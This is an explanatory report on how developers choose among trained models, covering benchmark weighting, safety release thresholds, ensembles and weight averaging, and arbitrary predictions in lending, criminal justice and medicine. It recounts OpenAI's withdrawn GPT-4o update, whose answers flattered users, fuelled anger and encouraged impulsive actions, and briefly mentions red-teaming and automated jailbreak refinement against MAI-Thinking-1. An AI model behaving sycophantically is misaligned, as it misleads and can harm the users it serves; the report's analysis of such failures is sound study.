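Developers who compare models on several benchmarks have to decide how much each one counts, and a plain average counts them all equally. For the largest Tülu model, with 405 billion parameters, the second stage of training raised the average from 76.3 to 79.0. AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, accounted for about four-fifths of that increase, while the score on MATH fell from 63.4 to 59.9. The average also left out safety, which fell from 87.7 to 85.5. Someone choosing between these two checkpoints for a mathematics tutor would have preferred the earlier one, despite its lower average.

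Microsoft AI wrote its priorities into a formula for ranking models during pretraining:

*Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text*

Each term measures how badly the model predicts held-out text of that kind, so a lower total is better. Coding counts ten times as much as multilingual text. Fixing the weights in advance prevents developers from adjusting them to suit a favourite candidate, but the weights are still a human choice, and different weights would select different models. When the team later balanced the three specialists' skills in one model, they relied on public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and human evaluation.

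Human ratings are often too imprecise to separate close candidates. Raters compared Microsoft's finished model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks, and preferred Microsoft's model in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. Two checkpoints from the same training recipe will usually be closer in quality than two companies' models, so telling them apart would take many more comparisons.

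Developers sometimes have good reasons to choose an option that scored slightly below the best. Lambert and colleagues compared several formats for marking the turns in a conversation. The best format averaged 53.0, but they chose one that averaged 52.8 because the best one could have caused inconsistencies in later stages of training.

Microsoft AI vetoes any internal release candidate that falls below a threshold on a fixed set of safety evaluations or does worse than the last accepted release. Falling short on one measure is enough to exclude a candidate, so improvements elsewhere cannot hide a weakness in one category of harm. The team had seen a similar problem when scoring individual answers during training. Of the answers that broke its safety policy, 87.8% still received at least 3 out of 5 from the model that rated their general quality.

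Setting the threshold also takes judgement. In each release cycle, the team compares the safety, needless refusals and general quality of the recipes it has tried. It looks for the point where further gains in safety begin to disproportionately increase needless refusals and reduce quality, and sets the threshold at a fixed percentile along this trade-off. The threshold therefore depends on what the current recipes can achieve rather than on a fixed level of acceptable harm. If all the recipes in one cycle were less safe, this calculation alone would lower the threshold, though the rule against doing worse than the previous release should limit the drop.

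### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare first-hand account of how a company weighed test scores against testers' impressions. The company often makes such an update by testing many small changes separately, combining them in one model and evaluating the result. At the time, a candidate model went through automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

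OpenAI's April candidate did well on the automated tests, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good results, and it released the model.

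OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April. By 27 April, the company knew there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Its responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began fully reverting to the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also counted these ratings, so its favourable results were not fully independent of the training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not come from these ratings.

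OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early-testing phase that users could opt into. One failure cannot show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers often doubt good models, a strict veto would block many of those too.

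### The checkpoint tested and the checkpoint released

Developers may also publish test results for a different model from the one they release. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, it published a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on several benchmarks. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator thezvi quotes an explanation from Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name. Roon said that OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause severe harm, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon expected the released version to do better.

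Roon defended the practice by saying that these evaluations serve to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But this purpose makes the mismatch more serious because, as thezvi argues, a test for dangerous abilities should put an upper limit on what the released model can do, and results from a weaker checkpoint cannot do that. OpenAI had given no substantive reply two days after thezvi asked which results applied to the released model. A later version of the card identifies the two checkpoints and the tests that used each.

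Results from an earlier checkpoint still have some value, since Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks. But their models had all received the same amount and kind of safety training. The two o1 checkpoints differed in how well they followed instructions, which can affect almost any other test result.

Developers cannot avoid the gap entirely if they use test results to improve the model. Microsoft AI organised fifteen rounds of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, on successive versions of MAI-Thinking-1. The testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, and the developers added what they learned to the training data. In the highest-priority problem areas, the testers' success rate was about 22% lower for the final candidate than before the changes. Microsoft does not report how often the same attacks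 still worked.

A repeated test is also weaker evidence than the first one. Outside testers found that MAI-Thinking-1 was vulnerable to an automated method that keeps refining a jailbreak until it works. The team then trained the model on examples produced with a similar method, and such attacks succeeded much less often. Because the repeated test used the kind of attack the model had been trained on, the improvement may not extend to methods that nobody has tried.

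### Discarded runs

Outsiders cannot work out the selection bias of these released models from the companies' own accounts, because they would need at least the number of candidates and the spread of their scores. OpenAI describes how it compared one update with the model already in use, but not how many other candidates it rejected. Microsoft AI explains its safety threshold, but not how many candidates failed it or how the team chose among those that passed. Outside researchers revealed Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena.

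Microsoft AI discloses some of its unsuccessful work, including the comparison of the two data mixtures and the points at which training runs collapsed. Its pretraining software runs every calculation in a fixed order, so the company could in principle recreate a discarded pretraining run exactly. Outsiders cannot, because Microsoft keeps the full list of its training data private, partly for competitive reasons. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold the number of candidates and their scores, because a rival would learn much less from them about how to build the model.

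## When is one run better than an ensemble?

An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than its typical member, because the members make different mistakes. But it takes several times as much computation to run, and several long written answers are hard to merge. Developers of language models therefore often average the weights of several runs into a single model. Picking one run is still better when the others are clearly worse or when averaging doesn't improve the result.

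### Why combining runs helps

Suppose *K* models each predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the ensemble reports their average. Write *y* for the true value, *f*<sub>k</sub> for the prediction of model *k* and *f̄* for the average prediction. Then

*(f̄ − y)² = (1/K) Σ (f*<sub>k</sub> *− y)² − (1/K) Σ (f*<sub>k</sub> *− f̄)²*

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. If the true temperature is 10 degrees and two models predict 8 and 11, their squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The ensemble predicts the average of 8 and 11, which is 9.5, so its squared error is 0.25. The difference of 2.25 is the disagreement, since each model's prediction is 1.5 degrees from the average and 1.5 squared is 2.25.

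Disagreement cannot be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. It can still be larger than the best member's. If the two models had predicted 10 and 14, the first would have been exactly right and the ensemble two degrees too high.

Something similar happens when models vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose each of five models is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

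*10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942*

The vote is therefore right 94.2% of the time. This gain shrinks quickly if the models share errors. Suppose all five fail on the same 10% of questions, perhaps because of a mistake in the training data, and err independently on the rest. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right 89.0% of the time. If they all fail on the same 15% of questions, the majority is right 84.8% of the time, and at 20% the vote is no better than a single model. Adding more models would not help much, because accuracy in the first case cannot exceed 90%.

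Runs of one recipe share errors because some items are hard for all of them. Voting makes the recipe's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. With Jordan's image networks, a vote of five runs would raise the success rate from 60.7% to 69.5% on one image but lower it from 36.2% to 25.4% on a harder one.

Voting can help even when picking the best run gains almost nothing, as with Jordan's networks, because it cancels much of the random variation in the runs' answers on individual images. Picking one run is better when some runs are much worse than others. If three independent models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, so the first model is more accurate alone.

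### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed a simple ensemble method for neural networks, which they called deep ensembles. The developer trains the same architecture on the same data several times with different seeds and averages the predicted probabilities. The researchers presented it as a way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, because when the models disagree on a question, the training data probably did not determine the answer.

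Later experiments also found clear gains in accuracy. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) combined eight runs of an image classifier, with some averaging of checkpoints within each run. The error fell from 9.75% to 8.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.83% to 29.94% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. On satellite images, combining the outputs of eight runs lowered the error by about ten percentage points late in training, when single models had begun to overfit. Averaging checkpoints within one run gave only about half that gain.

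### Averaging weights instead of outputs

A model soup averages the weights themselves:

*w̄ = (w*<sub>1</sub> *+ w*<sub>2</sub> *+ … + w*<sub>K</sub>*) / K*

The result is one model of the usual size, which costs no more to use than any of the runs that went into it. The method works only if those runs are close to one another. Consider a tiny network with two internal units that computes

*max(0, u*<sub>1</sub>*x) + max(0, u*<sub>2</sub>*x)*

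With *u*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = −1, the network returns the absolute value of *x*. With *u*<sub>1</sub> = −1 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = 1, it does the same, because the two units have swapped roles. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives *u*<sub>1</sub> = *u*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input. An ensemble averages their outputs instead, so it would still return the absolute value of *x*. Large networks trained from different starting weights can differ in this way across thousands of units.

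Developers avoid the problem by starting every run from the same partly trained model, *w*<sub>0</sub>. For a small change *d* to the weights, a network's output changes almost in proportion:

*f(w*<sub>0</sub> *+ d) ≈ f(w*<sub>0</sub>*) + g · d*

where *g* is the gradient of the output at *w*<sub>0</sub>. If every run ends near *w*<sub>0</sub>, averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the runs' outputs. A soup of close models is then roughly an ensemble at the price of one model. The approximation gets worse as the runs move apart, and it gives no firm limit on how far they can go, so developers have to test whether a particular average works.

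Such averaging has become common late in pretraining. The three runs behind *Limite 1B* (2026) started from one checkpoint and differed in data order and learning rate. Their plain average beat each of them and the starting checkpoint on the mathematics test MATH-500. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes three runs that differed slightly in their data, and their average also beat each run.

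### Results from the OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI has published scores for individual runs and for their averages. The table compares two runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from midtraining, the stage after pretraining. The runs used different seeds, and Ettinger and colleagues merged them.

| Measure | First run | Second run | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
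| Coding (average) | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Science questions (average) | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 59.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 |

The averaged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than the better run. The paper lists the second run's score as 65.4, but its text reports a gain of 1.6 points over that run, which would make the score 68.1. The averaged model beat both runs in mathematics whichever score is correct. On MBPP, the second run alone scored slightly higher than the averaged model.

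Users of the finished base model did not get the whole benefit, because the mathematics score fell by about eight points in the next stage, which taught the model to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues ran that stage only once and averaged its last three checkpoints, which takes less compute than training several times.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on the earlier OLMo 2 models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. They midtrained a 7-billion-parameter model on six data mixes, with three data orders for each, and compared the best single run on each mix with the average of all three. The average was better in 21 of the 24 comparisons (six mixes on four measures), tied in two and worse in one.

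Most of the gains were small, and they ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 points on the main set of multiple-choice tests. In *LiLiuM* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2024), a report on eBay's language models, the team trained one model with three seeds and then decided to treat any improvement below one point as insignificant. Many of the OLMo 2 gains would not count under that rule of thumb. But the gains were consistent, and the comparison was hard because the best of three scores tends to include some luck. If an averaged model were no better than a fourth run, it would beat the best of the other three one time in four, and it would do so on all six mixes about one time in 4,000.

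Averaging did worse than the best single run in one case. On a sample of 200 mathematics questions, the best single run for one mix scored 60.5% and the averaged model scored 43.0%, a difference of 35 correct answers. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size. Walsh and colleagues write that averaging was always equal or better, so the figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, averaging can badly damage one skill while improving the rest, since the same averaged model gained 1.9 points on the multiple-choice tests.

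Averaging also did worse than the best run on some measures for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. One of its four runs scored 75.5 on MMLU, while the model made by averaging all four scored 75.0. A developer who cared only about MMLU would have kept that run. But in mathematics, the averaged model scored 53.9 and the best single run scored 51.9.

The gain in mathematics from averaging runs may depend on model size. It was 2.0 and 2.9 points for the two models with 32 billion parameters but 0.3 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Early tests on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed no comparable benefit, so Ettinger and colleagues kept a single run. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger OLMo 2 was also an average of more runs than the smaller one. Large models do not always benefit either, since averaging did not help the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

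The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, also comes from a single midtraining run, the third of three. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice among several data orders, but the documentation in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* calls the first two "just exploratory runs" and says that only the third used the final data mix. If so, the released model was not picked as the best of three equal candidates, and its score does not have the bias that such a selection would introduce.

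Outsiders may be unable to trace the released model even when it comes from a single run. Yahia and colleagues found that the published weights do not exactly match the last checkpoint of the third run, and they do not explain the difference.

### Choosing before combining

Developers who plan to combine runs often pick the best checkpoint from each run first. Ranjan and colleagues show that these checkpoints may not be the best ones to combine. They call it post-hoc reversal when one set of models is better individually but another set is better once combined.

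The clearest example uses CIFAR-10 with about 40% of its labels wrong. Single models had their lowest error after about five passes through the data, then began to memorise the wrong labels. Combined models kept improving until about pass 60. During those later passes, the networks kept learning useful patterns from the correctly labelled images, but their predictions for the mislabelled images changed between passes about twice as often as for the others. Averaging cancels much of this instability and keeps the useful patterns. In the error formula, the members' average error rises, but their disagreement rises more.

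Ranjan and colleagues therefore choose the stopping point by the combined model's score. With eight runs and 100 checkpoints each, there are 10<sup>16</sup> ways to take one checkpoint per run, so they require all runs to stop at the same pass, which leaves 100 candidates. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Test | Single model | Combined, each run chosen separately | Combined, chosen by joint score |
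|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75 | 8.30 | 8.24 |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.63 | 24.80 | 23.50 |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84 | 44.30 | 42.88 |
| Satellite images | 43.20 | 37.95 | 34.93 |
| Satellite images unlike the training data | 49.32 | 46.74 | 41.56 |

The test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so even a perfect classifier would have a high error in the second and third rows. With the original, nearly clean labels, the order of choosing and combining hardly mattered. On satellite images unlike the training data, choosing by the joint score raised the benefit of combining from 2.6 points to 7.8.

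The reversal also affects the choice of hyperparameters. On the satellite images, a constant learning rate produced the worst single models but the best combined ones, possibly because its runs varied more. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the best single network was about a fifth as wide as the best network for an ensemble. A developer who tunes hyperparameters on single runs may therefore choose poor ones for an ensemble.

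Language models can show the same effect, since many words may reasonably follow a text. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 eight times on a small set of conversations. Choosing by the joint score improved MMLU more than one and a half times as much as choosing each run separately. On the image datasets, the combined models' scores also fluctuated less between checkpoints, which makes it easier to choose a stopping point without being misled by a lucky result.

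### The case for a single run

A developer who has trained five runs in order to pick one can combine them into an ensemble without further training, but the ensemble takes more memory and computing power to use. Five models with 32 billion parameters each take up as much memory as one with 160 billion, and all five have to process every word. The developer could use the same computing power to run a larger single model, so the ensemble has to outperform that model as well as its own members to be worth using. Kondratyuk and colleagues found in 2020 that ensembles of smaller models are sometimes more efficient than a single large one.

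An ensemble is also harder to test. The reversals show that developers cannot predict its behaviour from tests of its members, so they have to test the combination and repeat the tests whenever a member changes. To investigate a complaint later, they need to have kept every member and the exact rule for combining them. If a bank's ensemble rejects a loan by three votes to two, no single calculation explains the decision, and two of the models would have approved it. A soup avoids these difficulties because it has only one set of weights, but developers still cannot rely on the members' test results because no training run produced those weights.

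Ensembles are also harder to use for long answers. Models can vote on a multiple-choice letter or the final number in a calculation, but five essays will almost never match word for word, so voting on them doesn't work. One solution is to average the models' probabilities for the next word, choose a word, add it to the text and repeat. This works directly only if the models divide text into the same tokens, and every model has to run at every step. Each model also has to continue a text that it might never have produced alone. For example, if three models give "Yes" the highest probability as the first word and two give "No", all five must then help to write the argument for whichever word is chosen.

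Another solution is to have each model write a complete answer and a further model rank or merge the answers. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) does both. The quality of the result then depends on the ranking or merging model, which may have its own faults. Microsoft AI trained one new model on the answers of three specialist models, which avoids the problem when the new model is used.

A single language model can also answer the same question several times and take a vote. This removes much of the luck in sampling, the *A* in the earlier formula. It does not correct mistakes that the model makes nearly every time, though another training run might not make them.

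### Members, weights and voting rules

A developer who uses an ensemble doesn't have to pick a single best run, but still has to decide which runs to include. For the larger OLMo 2 models, Walsh and colleagues averaged three runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion, because this worked better than averaging the three shorter runs alone. They were still selecting by score, since they compared at least two combinations and kept the better one.

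Ten finished runs can form 1,023 different groups, counting each single run as a group. If a developer scores every group on the validation set and keeps the best, that group's score has the same kind of selection bias as the score of the best single run. The developer can avoid the search by deciding in advance to combine all runs with equal weight, but then also has to decide in advance what to do with runs that fail.

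Combining runs also requires choosing how much each one counts. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 lists the seeds of the runs and says of the final model that "we just averaged the weights in Python". Equal shares are easy to justify because they leave nothing to tune. Tuning the shares on a small validation set may mostly fit noise, as with the merged models in *VibeTraining-Bench*.

The voting rule can matter even more. Suppose five models screen patients for a disease, and their errors are independent. Each model detects the disease in 80% of the patients who have it and wrongly flags 20% of those who do not.

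| Votes needed to flag a patient | Sick patients detected | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 99.97% | 67.2% |
| At least three of five | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.03% |

Every row uses the same models. A hospital that fears missing a case may accept many false alarms, while one with few specialists for follow-up examinations may not. A hospital could also have a doctor decide whenever the models disagree. With these five models, that would send about two thirds of all patients to the doctor.

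## What does the choice mean for people whom the model judges?

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, so a developer who picks one of them also determines whose loan application fails or which patient gets a wrong diagnosis. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) call such disagreement between models predictive multiplicity and illustrate it with a hundred data points, which could represent loan applicants.

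Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant has a car loan and whether they have credit-card debt. Applicants with exactly one of these repay. Those with neither default because they have no practice at repaying, and those with both default because they are overstretched. The lender adds or subtracts points for each fact and approves anyone who scores above a cut-off. No scoring rule of this kind gets all four groups right, but four different rules each get three right.

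| 25 applicants with | Would repay? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | reject | reject | reject | approve |
| card debt only | yes | approve | approve | reject | approve |
| a car loan only | yes | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| both | no | approve | reject | reject | reject |

All four models are 75% accurate, so accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer one over another. But an applicant who has only a car loan gets the money under model A and not under model B.

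### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure the problem relative to a baseline model *h*<sub>0</sub>, the one the developer plans to use. Its competitors are all models of the same type whose error rate is at most *ε* higher. They allow a small *ε* because a model that is slightly worse on the available data may turn out better in use. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer switched to a single competitor:

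*ambiguity = (1/n) Σ*<sub>i</sub> *max*<sub>h</sub> *1[h(x*<sub>i</sub>*) ≠ h*<sub>0</sub>*(x*<sub>i</sub>*)]*

*discrepancy = max*<sub>h</sub> *(1/n) Σ*<sub>i</sub> *1[h(x*<sub>i</sub>*) ≠ h*<sub>0</sub>*(x*<sub>i</sub>*)]*

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two models disagree about person *i* and 0 otherwise. With model A as the baseline and *ε* = 0, model D changes the decision for applicants with neither debt, C for those with only card debt, and B for those with only a car loan. All three also change it for applicants with both. Every applicant could therefore have had a different result, so ambiguity is 100%. Switching from A to any one of the other models changes the decision for two of the four groups, so discrepancy is 50%.

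Accuracy limits discrepancy. Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus *ε*. In the example, this limit is 50%, and the models reach it. If the baseline were 98% accurate, no equally accurate model could change more than 4% of decisions. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each competitor can change the decision for different people.

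Marx and colleagues computed both measures for eight datasets on US defendants and prisoners, where the models predict outcomes such as rearrest. Competitors could be at most one percentage point less accurate than the baseline. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on 5,380 people, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

These are worst cases, found by searching through every possible scoring rule. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models by varying only the settings of a standard program, ambiguity on COMPAS was 10% and discrepancy 7%. High ambiguity means that many people could have had a different result, but another training run might still be unlikely to give them one.

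The choice of model affects some groups more than others. For predictions of violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which applies similar measures to risk estimates, reports a different pattern for rearrest in general: 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The most affected group therefore depends on the outcome and the measure, so a developer has to check each case.

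### Decisions close to a coin flip

Researchers can estimate how likely a person is to get a different result by retraining a model many times and counting how often the result changes. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by resampling the training data. They drew people at random from the training set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then trained a model on it. They did this 101 times and ran all 101 models on the same test cases.

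For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree. If *B*<sub>0</sub> models predict "no" and *B*<sub>1</sub> predict "yes", out of *B* in total, it equals

*1 − 2B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> */ (B(B − 1))*

Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. It does not depend on whether the prediction is right, so it is also 1 if all 101 models make the same mistake.

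On COMPAS, with random forests, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so if a court used one of these models, their result would be close to a coin flip. Resampling changes the data as well as the random draw, so these figures probably overstate the effect of changing only the seed.

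Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into an ensemble that abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, it answers only if at least 87 agree. They also tried a double ensemble, in which each of the 101 members is an ensemble that votes. This makes the members more stable, so they agree more often and the double ensemble abstains less. The table gives error rates in per cent, counting only people for whom the ensemble gave an answer.

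| Task and type of error | Groups | Single models, on average | Ensemble | Double ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, false negatives | women / men | 5.3 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 7.6 | 4.9 / 10.7 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic / other | 10.1 / 9.4 | 3.3 / 2.2 | 8.0 / 5.8 |
| COMPAS, false positives | non-white / white | 14.7 / 12.6 | 11.4 / 8.4 | 12.9 / 11.1 |

Accuracy improved in every case. On the income data, the overall error fell from 17% for single models to 8% for the simple ensemble and 14% for the double ensemble. Much of the gain came from leaving out hard cases, since the error was close to 40% among people for whom the simple ensemble abstained. By these figures, it must have abstained for roughly a quarter of the people, and it did so more often for men than for women. On COMPAS, random forests would have left almost half of the cases undecided. Someone else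 then has to decide those cases, and the experiment does not show that a human judge would be more consistent.

Cooper and colleagues were more surprised to find almost equal error rates between groups in nearly all of the standard datasets once they took arbitrariness into account, although they had done nothing to make the models fairer. The income data were one of two exceptions. Abstention does not explain this result, at least for mortgages and COMPAS, where the average gap was already small for single models (0.7 and 2.1 points) and the simple ensemble widened it slightly, to 1.1 and 3.0 points. The average gaps were small because Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models. Individual models had very different error rates for the two groups, but these differences largely cancelled out.

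A training recipe can thus produce models whose error rates are nearly equal across groups on average, even if the error rates of the model a developer keeps are not. Cooper and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which usually compared a handful of models, are unreliable evidence of unfairness in these datasets. But the developer deploys one model, and if its errors fall mainly on one group, the average over models nobody uses doesn't help the people in that group. Equal error rates are also weak evidence of fairness if the records are biased, for instance because police arrest members of one group more readily.

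### Equally accurate models in medicine

The random seed alone can change a model's diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

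In the study, two models counted as equally valid if the 95% confidence intervals of their error rates overlapped. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were worse than the best of their set. The standard is lenient, especially for small test sets. On a test set of 156 breast ultrasounds, models with error rates of 7% and 17% would count as equally valid, though a patient would have good reason to prefer the first.

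Lockfisch and colleagues therefore also applied McNemar's test, which uses only images that exactly one of two models got right. This test distinguishes more models. For one architecture on CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. That comparison exaggerates the differences somewhat, because part of the best model's lead is luck. 67% were indistinguishable from the first model they had trained.

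The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasounds, depending on the architecture. Like ambiguity, this measure counts an image even if only one model differs from the rest. In the same two settings, two models picked at random disagreed on about 0.4% of blood cell images and 10.6% of breast ultrasounds. Even so, about one breast ultrasound patient in ten would get a different result from a different seed.

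Lockfisch and colleagues propose a consensus rule in which several models classify each image, give a diagnosis only if they all agree and otherwise refer the case to a doctor. With groups of two, five and ten models, the answers became more accurate and usually more stable. On CT scans with one architecture, agreement rose from 95.9% between two single models to 97.5% between two groups of ten. On breast ultrasounds, agreement fell slightly with two of the four architectures. The measure may understate the benefit, because a case that the second group referred to a doctor does not count as agreement.

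Larger groups of models refer more cases. On chest X-rays, the models agreed on many wrong diagnoses, and the consensus rule accepted these as safe. The study did not examine how doctors would use the referrals or whether patients would be better off.

Where more accurate models were available, they disagreed with one another less often. Replacing a small network with a larger version raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points. On X-rays, accuracy and overall agreement hardly changed, but 5.2% of the images moved between the stable and unstable groups. An upgrade that barely changes the averages can therefore still make the result arbitrary for patients whose result was previously stable.

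### How much the seed changes gaps between groups

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy directly compared the effects of the seed and a deliberate design choice in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a speech-to-text model using up to six seeds and varied how strongly it compresses the audio, from 168 units per ten seconds down to 63. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, for speakers grouped by characteristics such as ethnicity, age, gender and accent.

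With 460 hours of training speech, the standard deviation was larger across seeds than across compression levels in 23 of 30 comparisons, which covered six ways of grouping speakers and five measures of inequality. With 960 hours, it was larger across seeds in only 6 of 30. The added recordings were also more varied, and quantity alone does not seem to explain the change, because the spread between seeds grew when training speech increased from 100 to 460 hours.

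Before seeing any results, Ginjala and colleagues chose as their main measure the difference between the worst and best error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced test with three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3% (p = 0.009). But compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

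On the usual validation test, which used held-out recordings like those in the training data, the six seeds had error rates within 0.04 points of one another. But on a public collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best validation score did worst. This is underspecification, and it affects some speakers more than others. Among Black speakers, for whom the model worked worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. A study of a single run would normally report an error bar only 1.76 points wide.

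Ginjala and colleagues use the spread to set a rule for comparing two systems when each comes from a single run. The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap across seeds was 0.108, so the difference between the two systems' gaps must exceed 0.108 × √2 × 1.96, or 0.30, to fall outside the range that covers 95% of differences due to the seed alone. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from six seeds of one English-language model. But if a company announces a fairer speech recogniser after one run and the difference is smaller than this, the improvement may be due only to the seed.

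### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

Many people would object to a decision that depends on a random seed, even if it harmed no group more than another. Ganesh and colleagues borrow the image of a judge who flips a coin, except that here the developer flipped it earlier, during training. Cooper and colleagues see a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions and raise the question of due process. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment. They doubt that a patient can give informed consent to a recommendation when an equally valid model would have made a different one.

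Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a reply by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. In their view, an employer who rejects good applicants for no good reason mainly damages the business, and applicants have no general right that employers pursue their own interests efficiently. The decision can still wrong applicants if it violates another right, for example if the employer promised to use certain criteria or discriminates by race. Creel and Hellman consider the harm more serious when many employers or lenders repeat the same arbitrary exclusion, because this can shut a person out of a whole area of life.

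Suppose a fifth of all equally good models would reject a certain qualified applicant, who applies to ten employers. If each employer uses an independently chosen model, the applicant will get two rejections on average, and the chance of being rejected by all ten is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, the average is still two rejections, but the chance of being rejected by all ten is one in five. In practice, separate models often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes, so buying from different suppliers gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

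The two views lead to different remedies. If the problem is arbitrariness, developers should combine models until the answer no longer depends on the seed. But if every employer used the same ensemble, it would still reject the same people everywhere, and more consistently than a single model would. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among good models for each decision, which spreads the mistakes across more people. This makes each decision more arbitrary. It also wouldn't help a patient who has only one chance at a correct diagnosis.

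Ganesh and colleagues argue that the answer depends on whether a person has equivalent opportunities elsewhere. Job seekers usually apply to several employers, so some randomness may be acceptable or even useful in hiring. Consistency matters more in legal and medical decisions, which often offer no second chance. This distinction seems right, but applying it requires facts about the market that a developer may not know. If thirty other employers buy a model built for one, the moral problem changes, because an applicant rejected by one employer could be rejected by the others too.

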